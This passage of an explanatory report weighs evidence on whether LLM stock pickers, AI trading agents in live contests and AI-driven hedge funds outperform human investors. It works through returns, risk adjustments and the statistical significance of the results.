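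The risk adjustments differ too. Carlin and his co-authors compare each share with others that have similar characteristics, so a rise common to large, fast-growing companies with strong recent returns doesn't count as skill. A six-factor regression is meant to do the same, but the resulting alpha depends on the estimated exposures, and because the beta is suspiciously low, some of the market's rise could be counted as alpha.

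Finally, both records are short. The t-statistic that Chen and Pu report implies an unexplained volatility of about 15% a year. With 158 days of data, the true alpha could plausibly be between 9% and 83% a year, even before correcting for beta. If the household portfolios were equally volatile, a one-year record would need an alpha of 30% to reach a t-statistic of 2. Carlin and his co-authors, who call their paper a preliminary report, could therefore have missed a real alpha of 10%. Nobody has yet demonstrated skill in these portfolios, but their result doesn't rule it out.

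The household study is the more relevant of the two for savers, because few people will submit a thousand questions every evening and trade when the market opens. A chatbot's portfolio might still do better than the average household's own trading, but an index fund would too, without putting a fifth of the savings in one company.

### A hundred investors with one list

Asking many models, or one model many times, would help if the answers contained different information. Steven Edwards, in a paper summarized in QuantPedia's *Do LLM “Crowds” Produce Investment Signals?* (2026), tested this by having GPT-4o play 100 investors with different philosophies, such as buying cheap shares, following momentum or betting against the crowd. Each simulated investor picked 50 American shares, and Edwards put the 50 most popular into a portfolio.

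He then asked GPT-4o for a list again, this time without a character. Of the 50 companies on that list, 46 (92%) were also in the portfolio. Using only 25 of the characters reproduced about 88% of the portfolio. All 50 companies belonged to the S&P 500.

The earlier formula for independent bets shows why the other characters added so little. If 100 opinions have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, they are worth

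100 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.5) = 2

independent ones. Giving a model a new character changes the wording of its instructions, but the training text behind every answer stays the same.

With larger companies given more weight, the portfolio still earned 29.5% a year over the 561 trading days from January 2024, compared with 15.3% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. After adjustment for six factors, its alpha was about 10% a year, with a t-statistic of 3.27. The record is longer and the t-statistic higher than Chen and Pu's, although the method involved no research into individual companies.

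Steven Edwards doubts that the alpha he found reflects skill. He thinks the most likely explanation is that the portfolio held large technology companies while investors were bidding up AI-related stocks. The six factors include company size and momentum but nothing specific to AI, so any rise in these companies' shares beyond what their size and style would predict appears as alpha. His test started after the model's stated training cutoff, which guards against the model remembering what happened. But he ran it on past prices, so it protects less against hindsight than the two records collected day by day.

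His result is also a useful benchmark for other AI portfolios. If a plain request for 50 famous companies beats the index by 14 points a year, a more elaborate system should have to beat that list as well as the index over the same years to show that its research contributed anything.

### The fall in AI-related shares

Shares tied to AI fell sharply in autumn 2026, after all of these records had ended. Chen and Pu's results stop in January 2026, and the period of 561 trading days that began in January 2024 ended at about the end of March 2026. The tests on American shares therefore cover much of the rise in technology shares but not the fall.

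The fall would hurt concentrated portfolios most. Suppose Nvidia makes up 20% of a chatbot's portfolio and 8% of an index. If Nvidia drops by 25% and nothing else moves, the portfolio loses 5% and the index loses 2%. The gap widens if the portfolio's other holdings are technology companies that also fall.

At the rates Steven Edwards reports, $100 would have grown to about $178 in the chatbot's portfolio and $137 in the index fund. Such a fall would therefore have to be about 23% relative to the index to erase the portfolio's lead. A smaller relative fall would leave the portfolio ahead but lower the t-statistic, because the lead would be smaller and the returns more volatile.

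Chen and Pu's portfolio is harder to predict because it can move out of falling shares within a day. Its ratings did not reliably identify losers, but a portfolio that only buys just has to avoid the worst shares. If the top 20 kept a positive alpha through the autumn while technology shares fell, the earlier rise in technology shares could no longer explain the result. If the portfolio fell with them, its 50% gain would look much more like the return on Steven Edwards's list of famous companies.

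## AI agents trading in live markets

Chen and Pu's chatbot only rated companies, and the researchers calculated what investing in the ones it rated highest would have earned. A trading agent also decides how much to buy, when to sell and how much to borrow, and each trade changes the money available for the next. Since 2025, startups and universities have run contests in which such agents trade at live prices, some with real money. In most of these contests, the typical agent has lost money.

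### From prompt to order

Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes how trading works in Alpha Arena, a public contest that the American startup opened in October 2025. Every two or three minutes, a program sends the model fixed instructions and updated data on recent prices, trading volumes, indicators calculated from them, and the account's cash and open positions. The model replies in a set format with the asset, the direction of the bet, the quantity and the amount of borrowing. It also gives one price for taking the profit, another for cutting the loss, and an event that would cancel the plan. Software sends the order to the exchange, and the next update includes the new position and its exit plan.

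In that first contest, the models got no news and no history of their earlier decisions. Other systems supply both. Yu, Li and You (2025), in *LiveTradeBench*, write the general form as

today's allocation = f(today's holdings, prices and news; the same observations from recent days)

where f is the language model together with its instructions.

Nof1 published one trade in full. On 19 October 2025, with bitcoin at about $108,000, Claude Sonnet 4.5 bought 0.62 of a coin through an account worth $10,259. It used 20x leverage, so each dollar set aside for the trade controlled $20 of bitcoin. The position was worth about $67,000, or 6.5 times the account. The plan was to sell at $111,000 for a gain of about $1,840, or at $106,361 for a loss of about $1,030. Over the next 15 hours and 44 minutes, the program prompted the model 443 times, and the model returned "hold" each time. Bitcoin then crossed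 $111,000 and the position closed automatically, increasing the account by 18% on a price rise of less than 3%.

The model kept to its plan, but the profit is no evidence that it could forecast bitcoin. A price with no trend at all would reach $111,000 before $106,361 about 36% of the time, and

0.36 × $1,840 − 0.64 × $1,030 ≈ 0

so a trader who placed this bet at random would break even on average before fees, and would often have a win like this one to show.

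The reasons an agent gives for its trades are also unreliable. In *AStockArena*, Liu, Lai and colleagues (2026) had 13 models trade Chinese shares in real time and checked whether each trade matched the trading account, the agent's own report and the evidence available to it. They found at least one gap at 73% of 1,070 trading points, most often a lack of supporting evidence. The rate ranged from 52% for the best model to 91% for the worst.

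### Alpha Arena

In the first season, Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade perpetual futures on the Hyperliquid exchange for 17 days, ending on 3 November 2025. These contracts follow the price of a cryptocurrency, never expire, and let traders bet on a rise or a fall with borrowed money. Two models made a profit, and reports differ on how much the other four lost. The first column below comes from 新浪网's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), a review on the Chinese news portal Sina, and the second from the closing balances in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*.

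| Model | Return, 新浪网 | Return, ForkLog |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | +22.3% | +22.3% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | +4.9% | +4.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −30.8% | −42.0% |
| Grok 4 | −45.3% | −57.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −56.7% | −45.6% |
| GPT-5 | −62.7% | −58.7% |

Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* also reports a 63% loss for GPT-5, which supports the first column. The two sets of figures give similar losses for the whole group, 28% and 30% of its $60,000.

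A second round, which Nof1 called season 1.5, ran from 20 November 2025 into early December. Eight models traded tokens that track American technology shares and the Nasdaq-100 index. Each model started with $10,000 in each of four versions of the contest: a plain one, one with strict limits on losses, one that showed the other models' standings, and one that encouraged heavy borrowing. According to ThinkAdvisor, 6 of the 32 accounts finished in profit, and together the accounts lost about a third of the initial $320,000.

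Grok 4.20 had the best result, a 34.6% gain in the version with the standings, but luck alone could explain a gain that large. Suppose all 32 accounts had the same expected loss of a third and differed only by luck. For six to make a profit, their returns would need a standard deviation of about 37 percentage points, and the luckiest of the 32 would then gain around 44%. Grok's average gain of 12.1% over all four versions is harder to explain by luck, since good and bad luck should partly cancel over four accounts. But the four accounts traded the same few assets in the same two weeks, so their luck may not have cancelled much.

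Models given identical instructions also traded very differently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never bet on prices falling, while Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro often did. Small changes to the instructions also mattered. When Nof1 listed prices from newest to oldest, several models read them in the opposite order, despite a note in the prompt explaining the order, and so mistook rises for falls.

Nof1 itself warned against naming a best trading model from a single season. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) measured how much results vary between runs of the same model. It tested models repeatedly on past markets, with safeguards against hindsight, and changed only the random seed, which sets the chance element in a model's answers. Two runs of the same model ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. Across 91 runs of six models, none had a statistically significant alpha,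 and exposure to the market and to common investment styles accounted for a median of 78% of the return.

A second season of Alpha Arena would have tested newer models. Nof1 planned to add web search, more time for reasoning and decisions in several steps, but 新浪网 reported on 27 November 2026 that the season had not started, so Alpha Arena has no results from after December 2025. According to ThinkAdvisor, the blog Flat Circle compared 11 other contests and found at least one profitable model in each, but a profitable median model in only two. Hearing only about the winners would therefore give readers the wrong idea about every contest. One such winner, Alibaba's Qwen, made the largest profit in a live currency-trading test, according to HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026).

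### Agents and people on the same exchange

Contests between models can't show whether a person would have done better. DX Research Group (DXRG), which runs trading agents for the public, has compared its agents with human customers of Hyperliquid, the exchange they trade on. DXRG's users choose settings such as risk and trading frequency and describe a strategy in words. The agent then trades perpetual futures at Hyperliquid's prices. In summer 2026 almost all the active agents ran on one model, Qwen 3.7 Plus. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) report these figures for the days up to 15 August in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*. A round trip is one position opened and later closed.

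| Measure | Agents | Human traders |
|---|---|---|
| Round trips that made money, over four days | 41% of 353 | 50% of 16,009 |
| Median return on a round trip | −0.094% | +0.002% |
| Median holding time | 2.05 hours | 2.18 hours |
| Accounts ahead over the week | 15% of 117 | 53% of 4,828 |
| Positions that bet on a rise | about 78% | about 60% |

Most of the agents traded with simulated money. The simulation filled every order at the current price, left out the funding payments that holders of perpetual futures periodically make to each other, and closed failing positions later than the exchange would have. These differences all helped the agents, so they can't explain why the agents trailed.

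The human sample has the opposite problem, because it overstates human performance. Barton and colleagues took it from the exchange's leaderboard and kept only traders with between $1,000 and $100,000, which excludes anyone who had already lost nearly everything. They also report a sample of 1,961 traders, although the weekly figure covers 4,828 accounts.

The trading record is also short. If the 353 round trips were independent, the standard error of the agents' success rate would be 2.6 points, and the nine-point gap would be about 3.5 standard errors. But positions opened on the same day tend to win or lose together, and Barton and colleagues find that ignoring this makes error ranges in their data about 2.5 times too narrow. With that correction, the gap is only 1.4 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. The weekly gap of 38 points is too large to dismiss this way, but much of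 it could come from one bad week for cryptocurrencies, since the agents bet on rising prices more often than the people did.

Results over a longer period were similar, though they include no human comparison. From 8 June to 26 July the agents lost a combined $217,000, and they would have lost $148,000 even if trading had been free. In an earlier DXRG system, agents running on Qwen3-235B traded small, volatile "memecoins" with users' real money in 3,505 accounts for three weeks in February and March 2026. Only 16% of those accounts made a profit, though a 2.3% fee on every swap would have made that hard for anyone.

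By contrast, AI agents lost less than people in a contest run by Aster, another cryptocurrency exchange. Aster gave 70 people and 30 agents $10,000 each to trade for two weeks. Aster (2026) reports that the people lost 32.2% overall and the agents 4.5%. The exchange forcibly closed positions for 43% of the people and none of the agents, because losses had used up the money backing those positions.

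The rules of the contest explain at least some of this. According to ForkLog's *Human Team Defeated by AI in Aster Trading Tournament*, participants kept their profits and Aster covered their losses. An even chance of winning or losing $10,000 was therefore worth $5,000 on average to a participant, so it made sense to take as much risk as possible. Most people who do that will lose and a few will win a lot, which is consistent with humans taking the top seven places. The agents may have lost little because they took less risk, but people might also have taken less risk with their own savings.

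### Two famous funds as the human side

Jiang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models*, compared AI models with more accomplished investors. For a project called InvestLogicBench, they gave several models $10,000 each in simulated money on 19 November 2025 and let them trade every hour in American shares and exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which are funds whose units trade on an exchange like shares. Two ETFs stood in for human experts, one from the firm of Bill Miller, who once beat the S&P 500 for 15 years in a row, and one from ARK Invest, the firm of the technology investor Cathie Wood. The results by 9 January 2026 were as follows.

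| Portfolio | Return over seven weeks |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | +14.2% |
| Miller's ETF | about +10% |
| Wood's ETF | about +8% |
| S&P 500 fund | +4.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +0.7% |
| GPT-5 | −1.0% |

Jiang and colleagues attribute the funds' results to experts' independent reasoning, which they think the models lack. They point out that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 sold during a brief fall in November and missed the recovery. This does not explain why DeepSeek-V3 beat both funds.

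Two funds are also a poor sample of human investors. The researchers picked them because their founders are famous. Most managers of large-company funds trail the index, so two other funds might easily have done so too. The funds and the agents also invested under different conditions. The funds invest clients' money for years under a published strategy, while each agent started with cash and could trade every hour for seven weeks.

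The returns are also not adjusted for risk. While the index gained 4.3%, a fund with a beta of 2 would have been expected to gain about 8% without any skill. Holding volatile technology shares through a rally might explain all of either fund's lead and much of DeepSeek's.

### Records that ended in profit

In LiveTradeBench, which ran for 50 trading days from 18 August to 24 October 2025, all 21 models made money on shares. Each model could divide simulated money among 15 large American companies and cash, but could not bet on prices falling. Returns ranged from 1.8% for a Qwen3 model to 6.3% for GPT-4.1.

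These results are good compared with Alpha Arena's, probably in large part because there was no borrowing. But the results table doesn't include an index fund or a portfolio that simply held the 15 companies in equal amounts, so it doesn't show that any model beat the market. The formula for updating the accounts also leaves out trading costs. The best and worst results differ by 4.5 points, which is less than the average gap between two runs of the same model in Wang's study, though the tests differ too much for an exact comparison.

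To check whether the models were guessing, Yu and colleagues delayed each model's decisions. If the decisions depended on current information, a delay should reduce the return. For shares, a two-day delay raised the return by 0.03%, so acting promptly brought no benefit. On Polymarket, a site for betting on events such as interest rate changes, delays reduced returns by about 2%. The models did respond to news there, but 17 of the 21 models still lost money, including GPT-4.1, which did best at shares but lost 34% on Polymarket.

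In *When Agents Trade*, Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents live on two shares and two cryptocurrencies for two months. Unlike Yu and colleagues, they also reported the result of buying and holding each asset. Their best agent for Tesla shares, which ran on GPT-4.1, gained 40.8% with a Sharpe ratio of 6.47, while holding the shares gained 46.9% with a Sharpe ratio of 6.00. The agent earned less than holding but took less risk, and a difference of 0.47 between Sharpe ratios means very little over two months. The same agent gained 3.8% on BioMarin, a drug company whose shares fell 6.9%, and lost 3.3% on bitcoin, which rose slightly.

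In *Inside the Trading Loop*, Jia, Yu and colleagues (2026) report that their simulated brokerage account gained 34.5% between 11 March and 28 August 2026, while a fund that tracks the S&P 500 gained 14.4%. They had designed the system so that two AI analysts, both running on Claude Haiku 4.5, would read company news and judge the state of the economy. But the account ran for the whole period on fallback formulas, which were meant for when a model failed to reply. The profit therefore came from a fixed rule that ranked about 160 shares by their rise over the past one and three months and aimed to hold the top ten.

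The account also fell further from its peak than the index fund did, by 26.8% at worst compared with 6.3%, and its Sharpe ratio was lower. An investor who borrowed enough to hold 2.4 times as much of the index fund would have earned about the same as the account before interest on the loan, with a worst fall of about 15%.

Jia and colleagues later replayed those months with the language models switched on. Versions with and without the models all gained between 55.5% and 58.7%, and keeping a constant 5% in cash did about as well as letting a model decide how much to keep. The models had little or no detectable benefit in this test. The replay also shows that backtests can overstate real returns, since it beat the real account by 25.8 percentage points over the dates they share. Part of that gap arose because the real account completed no trades for a stretch and was left holding shares it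 should have sold.

### How the agents lost money

The first fault Nof1 noticed was overtrading: in early trials, agents took tiny profits so often that fees wiped out the gains. Nof1 responded by requiring an exit plan for each position and asking for fewer, larger bets, but some models kept trading heavily. In the first season, Gemini 2.5 Pro made 238 trades and Qwen3-Max made 43. Barton and colleagues use a fee of 0.055% for each purchase or sale on the same exchange. At that rate, opening and closing a position as large as the account costs 0.11% of the account, so 238 such trades would cost 26% of it and 43 would cost less than 5%. Borrowing raises these percentages because the fee applies to the whole position, including the borrowed part.

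Yet Qwen had no settled habit of patience. In the second round, in the version where Grok 4.20 made 158 trades, Qwen made 1,418.

Fees made up only about a third of the losses at DXRG. A worse fault was position size, which traders did not adjust for volatility. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed positions into six equal groups by how much the price had been moving beforehand. The typical hourly move ranged from 0.31% in the calmest group to 1.75% in the most volatile, but the median leverage was 5 in every group. At that leverage, a typical hour changed the trader's stake by 1.5% in the calmest group and 8.8% in the most volatile. To keep the risk constant, traders would have had to reduce leverage from 5 in the calmest group to about 0.9 in the most volatile.

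The median position lost 0.11% in the calmest group and 0.98% in the most volatile, and the share that ended in liquidation (a forced closure by the exchange) rose from 0.7% to 4.3%. Liquidations were rare, at 205 positions, but they accounted for 74% of the money lost on losing trades. Most came from agents that chased rising or falling prices and whose owners had set the trading frequency to its maximum. Leverage also depended largely on the owner's risk setting, so the liquidations weren't entirely due to the model's poor judgement.

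DXRG instructed the model to calculate how far the price could move before liquidation, but this didn't help. The model did the calculation in 45% of cases, and the positions it then took were the same size as the others. They were liquidated more often, 5.8% of the time against 1.2%, probably because the model tended to do the calculation when it was about to make an aggressive bet.

Barton and colleagues also fault the agents for failing to keep their gains. Within a day of opening, 43% of positions had been at least 3% ahead at some point, and almost half of those closed at a loss. Much of this would happen by chance, even without bad selling. With a typical hourly move of about 0.8%, a price with no trend rises 3% above its starting level at some point in the next 24 hours roughly 45% of the time, so the agents' entries were no better than chance. Many positions closed within a few hours,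 so some of the missed gains may have come after the agent had sold.

If software had automatically closed every position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain, the agents' average result would have been 0.39 percentage points better. About 60% of that improvement came from avoiding liquidations. But none of the 16 exit rules that Barton and colleagues tried would have made the agents profitable.

Some of the agents' choices depended more on what they were shown than on market conditions. DXRG showed its agents a list of the three cryptocurrencies that had risen most, and they bought the third 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was not on the list. Errors in the agents' stored notes also persisted. One agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its owner had deleted, and was still citing it three weeks later. When many agents use the same model and see the same information, they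 are likely to make the same mistake at the same time. In the memecoin contest, 1,544 of 3,454 active agents bought the same token within one hour.

### Would better data and execution help?

Jim Moran, who writes Flat Circle, told ThinkAdvisor that the public contests put agents at a disadvantage because they lack the private research that hedge funds buy and get worse prices on their orders. He expects that one of these agents would do better inside a good hedge fund. Jay Azhang, the founder of Nof1, also thinks that language models need sophisticated software and data around them "to even give them a chance". His company plans to sell such software, so he has a financial interest in this claim, but his own contests support the view that models do poorly on their own.

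DXRG's simulated accounts had perfect execution, with every order filled at the current price, but they would have lost money even without fees. Better execution can reduce a loss, but it can't make forecasts that are no better than chance profitable.

More publicly available data has not helped either. Barton and colleagues gave a model up to 770,000 tokens of additional text (a token is a word or part of one) and found no reliable improvement in its picks. Recommendations from a separate research agent had no measurable value. Wang's agents bought the shares with the most positive news, yet earned just as much when he removed the headlines. None of these experiments tested private data, the kind Moran has in mind.

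Language models may be better suited to a narrower task than trading. Intelligent Alpha, a firm whose fund uses language models, gives ten of them company filings, analysts' forecasts and web searches, and asks them whether earnings estimates will rise or fall. ThinkAdvisor reports that ChatGPT was right 68% of the time in the last quarter of 2025. That was the best result so far, but it comes from a firm that sells a fund, and investors can't profit from a correct earnings forecast if the share price already reflects it.

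The one direct comparison of newer and older models found no sign that newer ones do better. In June 2026, DXRG replayed 416 situations that its agents had faced and asked three models what they would do, among them Claude Fable 5 and Qwen 3.7 Plus. On average, each model's choices fell short of the best available one by 2.63% to 2.64%, a difference too small to matter. Claude Fable 5 was more consistent. When the researchers repeated a question and removed the option of doing nothing, it changed its answer 35% of the time, compared with 90% to 95% for the Qwen models. But its picks were no better than chance, and its test cost $204 to run, against $8 for Qwen 3.7 Plus. The replay doesn't show what a model would earn in a live account. It also gave the newer model the same information and the same few choices as the old ones, so it didn't test whether the newer model would do better in a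 better-designed system.

Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, makes a different objection in *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It*. He argues that many practical techniques of professional quantitative traders have never been published, so a model can't have learned them from its training text, and that public bots are crude compared with the systems they compete against. He knows of no public bot with a lasting advantage. He expects anyone who builds one to stop posting about it and trade, because that pays better. Public contests can't settle whether he is right, because the agents that would prove his point are the least likely to enter.

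## The returns of hedge funds that use AI

The best trading systems may never enter a public contest, but hedge funds have traded clients' money with machine learning for more than a decade, and many report their returns. The main study of those returns, *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management* (Chen, Sialm and Xu, 2026), found that AI funds beat other hedge funds in the early years but later lost their lead.

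### Records that funds choose to publish

Researchers who study hedge funds depend on commercial databases, such as the one from Hedge Fund Research (HFR). Funds join these databases voluntarily, often to attract clients.

A fund that joins a database can also supply its returns from earlier years, which researchers call backfill. Suppose a firm starts ten funds with no skill, each with an annual volatility of 10%. After two years, it lists the best three and closes the others. Luck alone will inflate the returns in the three backfilled histories by an average of about 7.5 percentage points a year.

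A database that keeps closed funds can still have survivorship bias, because a failing fund may stop reporting before its last and largest losses. Very successful funds that no longer want clients also have little reason to report, and their absence makes the industry look worse than it is.

These errors cancel out in a comparison of two groups of funds only if they affect both groups equally. New kinds of fund have short histories, so backfilled months can make up a larger share of their record. An early lead for AI funds therefore warrants more caution than one built up over decades.

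### People and programs before 2015

Harvey, Rattray and colleagues (2017), in *Man vs. Machine*, compared systematic and discretionary funds using HFR data on more than 9,000 funds from June 1996 to December 2014. They removed backfilled returns and included funds that had closed. They classified a fund as systematic if its description contained "algorithm", "approx", "computer", "model", "statistical" or "system", even as part of a longer word, and classified all others as discretionary.

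The table shows average yearly results after trading costs and fees. Macro funds bet on whole markets, such as currencies, bonds and commodities, while equity funds trade shares.

| | Systematic macro | Discretionary macro | Systematic equity | Discretionary equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return above cash | 5.01% | 2.86% | 2.88% | 4.09% |
| Alpha | 4.85% | 1.57% | 1.11% | 1.22% |
| Unexplained volatility | 10.9% | 5.1% | 3.2% | 4.8% |
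| Alpha ÷ unexplained volatility | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

The last row is the information ratio from the first section. Multiplying it by the square root of 18.6, the number of years covered, gives t-statistics between 1.1 and 1.9, so even this long record doesn't firmly establish alpha for any of the four groups. It also doesn't establish whether systematic or discretionary funds did better. Systematic macro funds had an alpha 3.28 points higher than discretionary ones, but the difference had a t-statistic of 1.66, and the two kinds of equity fund had almost the same alpha.

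The gap between systematic and discretionary macro funds also depends heavily on the risk model. Many systematic macro funds follow trends and tend to gain when markets move far in either direction. Options that pay off after large moves in the S&P 500 do the same, but they lose money on average because investors pay for the protection. The model therefore sets a lower expected return for funds that behave like these options, which adds 3.2 points to the alpha of systematic macro funds and 1.3 points to that of discretionary ones. Without this adjustment, the gap would shrink to roughly 1.4 points. Harvey and his co-authors also left out a factor for trend-following itself, on the grounds that it was not well known in 1996. Some of the alpha may therefore come from a simple rule that investors could now copy.

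All four authors had worked for or advised Man Group, which sells systematic funds, although they concluded only that the two approaches had performed similarly. The choice of fund mattered more than the choice between people and programs. Within each of the four groups, a fund at the 75th percentile had an alpha between 5.9 and 10.5 points higher than one at the 25th.

The word list used by Harvey and colleagues could not separate programs that learn from data from programs that follow a formula written by a person, though this mattered less at the time. They noted that neural networks had been fashionable twenty years earlier and achieved little, but thought that faster computers had since made them credible. They also expected the distinction between systematic and discretionary funds to become less clear as discretionary managers invested in machine learning.

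### Identifying the AI funds

To separate AI funds from the rest, Chen and his co-authors began with more than 116,000 disclosures that investment advisers filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission between 2012 and 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. A language model sorted the filings into categories ranging from "AI-Autonomous", for advisers whose AI directly makes investment decisions, to "AI Risk Disclosure", for those that mention AI only as a risk. The researchers then used job postings to measure how much each adviser was hiring for AI work.

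Filings and job postings show which firms use AI, but a firm may run several funds. To compare returns, the researchers applied similar labels to the strategy descriptions of 7,896 American hedge funds in HFR's data from 2005 to 2024. A fund counted as AI-driven only if its description mentioned using AI techniques to make forecasts and generate trading signals, not just to support research.

The researchers had the database's historical information for each year. This matters because a study that used only the latest descriptions would wrongly credit AI for the early success of any fund that succeeded by other means and added "machine learning" to its description later.

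The labels still depend on what funds choose to disclose, so a fund that uses machine learning without mentioning it counts as non-AI. Language models can also label the same text differently. In *AI Disclosures and Fund Return Comovement*, Meng and Chen (2026) classified advisers' brochures by whether they disclosed using AI to invest, then gave the relevant passages from 365 of them to a second model with the same rule. The two sets of labels differed for 118 advisers, almost a third. Chen, Sialm and Xu used different descriptions, but the task was much the same.

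### A lead that disappeared

Before 2017, AI-driven hedge funds beat other hedge funds by about 50 basis points a month, or roughly 6% a year. In later years the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The monthly lead shrank by about 6 basis points a year, a rate that would eliminate a 50-basis-point lead in a little over eight years.

In an earlier count from another database, the data provider Eurekahedge also found that AI funds beat the average hedge fund, doing so in every year from 2011 to 2016 except 2012 (Gravrand, 2017).

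The AI funds' lead might have come from better firms rather than from AI, since a firm that can hire machine-learning specialists probably also has good traders and data. Chen and colleagues therefore compared AI funds with non-AI funds run by the same adviser. The AI funds beat the others by about 35 basis points a month, or 4.2% a year, which suggests that the strategy itself contributed. But a firm doesn't choose at random which of its funds will use AI. It may launch an AI fund when it has a promising new idea and leave its older funds as they are. Some of the 35 basis points would then come from the idea being new.

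Neither figure is a direct comparison with human investors, because the non-AI group includes funds that follow conventional computer rules as well as discretionary funds. Both figures measure a lead over other hedge funds, so they don't show whether clients would have done better in an index fund.

### Why the lead might have gone

With so few AI funds, their lead could be due to luck. They made up only 2.7% of the sample in 2023, and there were presumably fewer in earlier years. Suppose ten were reporting in a typical year before 2017, each with an unexplained volatility of 15% and a correlation with the others of 0.021, as Chen and colleagues found. The standard error of their average return over twelve years would be about 12 basis points a month, so a lead of 50 basis points a month would be four standard errors from zero. But AI funds held hardly any money before 2013. If most of the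 evidence comes from five years, the lead falls to 2.6 standard errors. Luck alone is therefore unlikely to explain the lead, though it could have made it look larger.

The later result is imprecise too. With fifty funds over eight years, the same assumptions give a standard error of 9 basis points a month, so a true lead of 18 basis points a month, or about 2% a year, could go undetected.

The timing makes asset growth an unlikely explanation for the AI funds' lost lead. AI-driven funds held between 0.3% and 0.6% of American hedge fund assets from 2014 to 2020. Their share rose sharply only from 2021, to between 1.2% and 1.4%, after the lead had already faded. In 2024 they held about $12 billion, mostly in strategies that trade liquid instruments such as futures, where orders move prices less. An individual fund can still grow too large for its strategy. Ardia and Barras, in an abstract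 for Université Paris Dauphine's *17th Annual Hedge Fund Research Conference*, report that most hedge funds have skill but lose much of its value as they grow. However, the average AI fund was only about half the size of the average hedge fund, so size should have hurt AI funds less than their rivals.

Competition, the explanation theory would predict, has more support. The lead also faded for funds that adopted AI early, so weak latecomers can't have caused the decline just by lowering the average. McLean and Pontiff found that published trading signals faded in a similar way. But if AI funds were mainly copying one another, their returns should move together, and Chen and colleagues now find that they hardly do.

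The rivals may instead have been funds without the AI label. A large quantitative firm could use machine learning to trade on the same signals without telling HFR. The gap could then close because the firm's trades used up the AI funds' profits, or because its own returns improved while theirs stayed the same. In the second case, AI would still be producing good returns, but some of them would be counted in the "non-AI" group. Telling the two cases apart would require tracking each group's alpha separately.

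### Whether AI funds trade alike

Chen and his co-authors have reported opposite results on whether AI funds move together. The August 2025 abstract of *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management* said that AI funds moved together more than other funds did. The 2026 version reports that they move together less, with an average correlation of 0.021 between two AI funds, compared with 0.124 between two non-AI funds in the same strategy category.

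Neither abstract explains the reversal. One possible cause is the choice of comparison group. AI funds are concentrated in diversified macro strategies, and funds with similar strategies tend to move together whether or not they use AI. Suppose non-AI funds have a correlation of 0.12 with others in their category and zero with funds outside it. If they are split equally between two categories, their average correlation over all pairs is 0.06. AI funds in a single category with a correlation of 0.08 would then look more alike than non-AI funds overall, but less alike than non-AI funds in the same category. Comparing funds within a category is the better test of whether AI makes them similar.

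The newer finding has some outside support. Meng and Chen used public filings from a much broader set of funds to compare 601 funds whose advisers disclose AI use with 1,422 whose advisers do not. They found no precise evidence that the AI group moved together more. They estimated that it moved together less, but whether the estimate was statistically different from zero depended on which language model had assigned the labels. In three market shocks, the shares sold by funds in the AI group overlapped slightly more, though each difference could have been due to chance.

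A low correlation between funds is good for clients who hold several AI funds. By the earlier formula for independent bets, 100 funds with a correlation of 0.021 diversify as well as about 32 independent ones, while 100 funds with a correlation of 0.124 diversify only as well as fewer than 8. But a low correlation isn't evidence of skill, because funds that trade on unrelated mistakes also have one.

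### Results in 2025 and 2026

Recent results don't show that machines generally outperform human investors. Goldman Sachs' *2026 Hedge Fund Industry Outlook* (2026) reports that hedge funds returned an average of 11.8% in 2025, and that fundamental strategies, which are based on analysing companies, had the strongest recent returns. Fortune (2026) reports that a Bridgewater fund that bases its decisions mainly on machine learning, and has raised more than $5 billion, gained 11%, close to the industry average. AQR, a quantitative firm, made 19.6% in its multistrategy fund.

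People also did better during the COVID-19 pandemic, when discretionary managed-futures funds outperformed systematic ones. Preqin's *Discretionary CTAs are outperforming their systematic counterparts* notes that discretionary funds had led before.

In the first half of 2026, hedge funds returned 7.0%, and the 100 largest returned 6.0%, according to Hedgeweek's *Largest hedge funds lag behind wider industry in H1 2026* (2026). The S&P 500 rose 10%, but hedge funds take less market risk. If cash returned 2% over the half-year and hedge funds had a beta of 0.4, an investor without skill would have expected 5.2%. Still, a client who only wanted the higher return would have done better with the index. Warren Buffett won a well-known bet that the S&P 500 would beat a selection of hedge funds over the ten years after 2007, as recounted in *Hedge Fund Performance*.

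Individual funds varied far more than these averages. 金融界's *波动市奖励主动进攻者! 小型对冲基金靠精选个股、事件催化与亚洲敞口斩获最强阿尔法* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, reports these returns for the same six months:

| Fund | Approach | Return |
|---|---|---|
| TAL China Focus | Asian shares linked to AI | 95.1% |
| Keystone | Asian shares linked to AI | 62.7% |
| CastleKnight | Selected shares and corporate events | 42.3% |
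| Qube's Torus | Quantitative | 18.6% |
| Millennium | Many teams and strategies | 10.5% |
| Citadel's Wellington | Many teams and strategies | 5.7% |

The article calls the largest gains alpha, but a manager could have made a large gain by holding a basket of shares in the Asian AI supply chain, without choosing well among them. One company in that supply chain, the chipmaker SK Hynix, had risen by about 850% in a year. Reporters also tend to list the winners of a period after it has ended, so the table can't show that stock pickers were better than quantitative funds on average.

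### China's quantitative funds

Chinese long-only quantitative funds, which buy shares but don't bet on falling prices, returned 44.7% in 2025 and beat discretionary managers by more than 20 percentage points. This is the largest recent claim for machines over people. Hedgeweek's *AI-powered quant funds attract billions as Chinese investors shift from stock pickers* (2026) quotes the figures from the broker Citic Securities.

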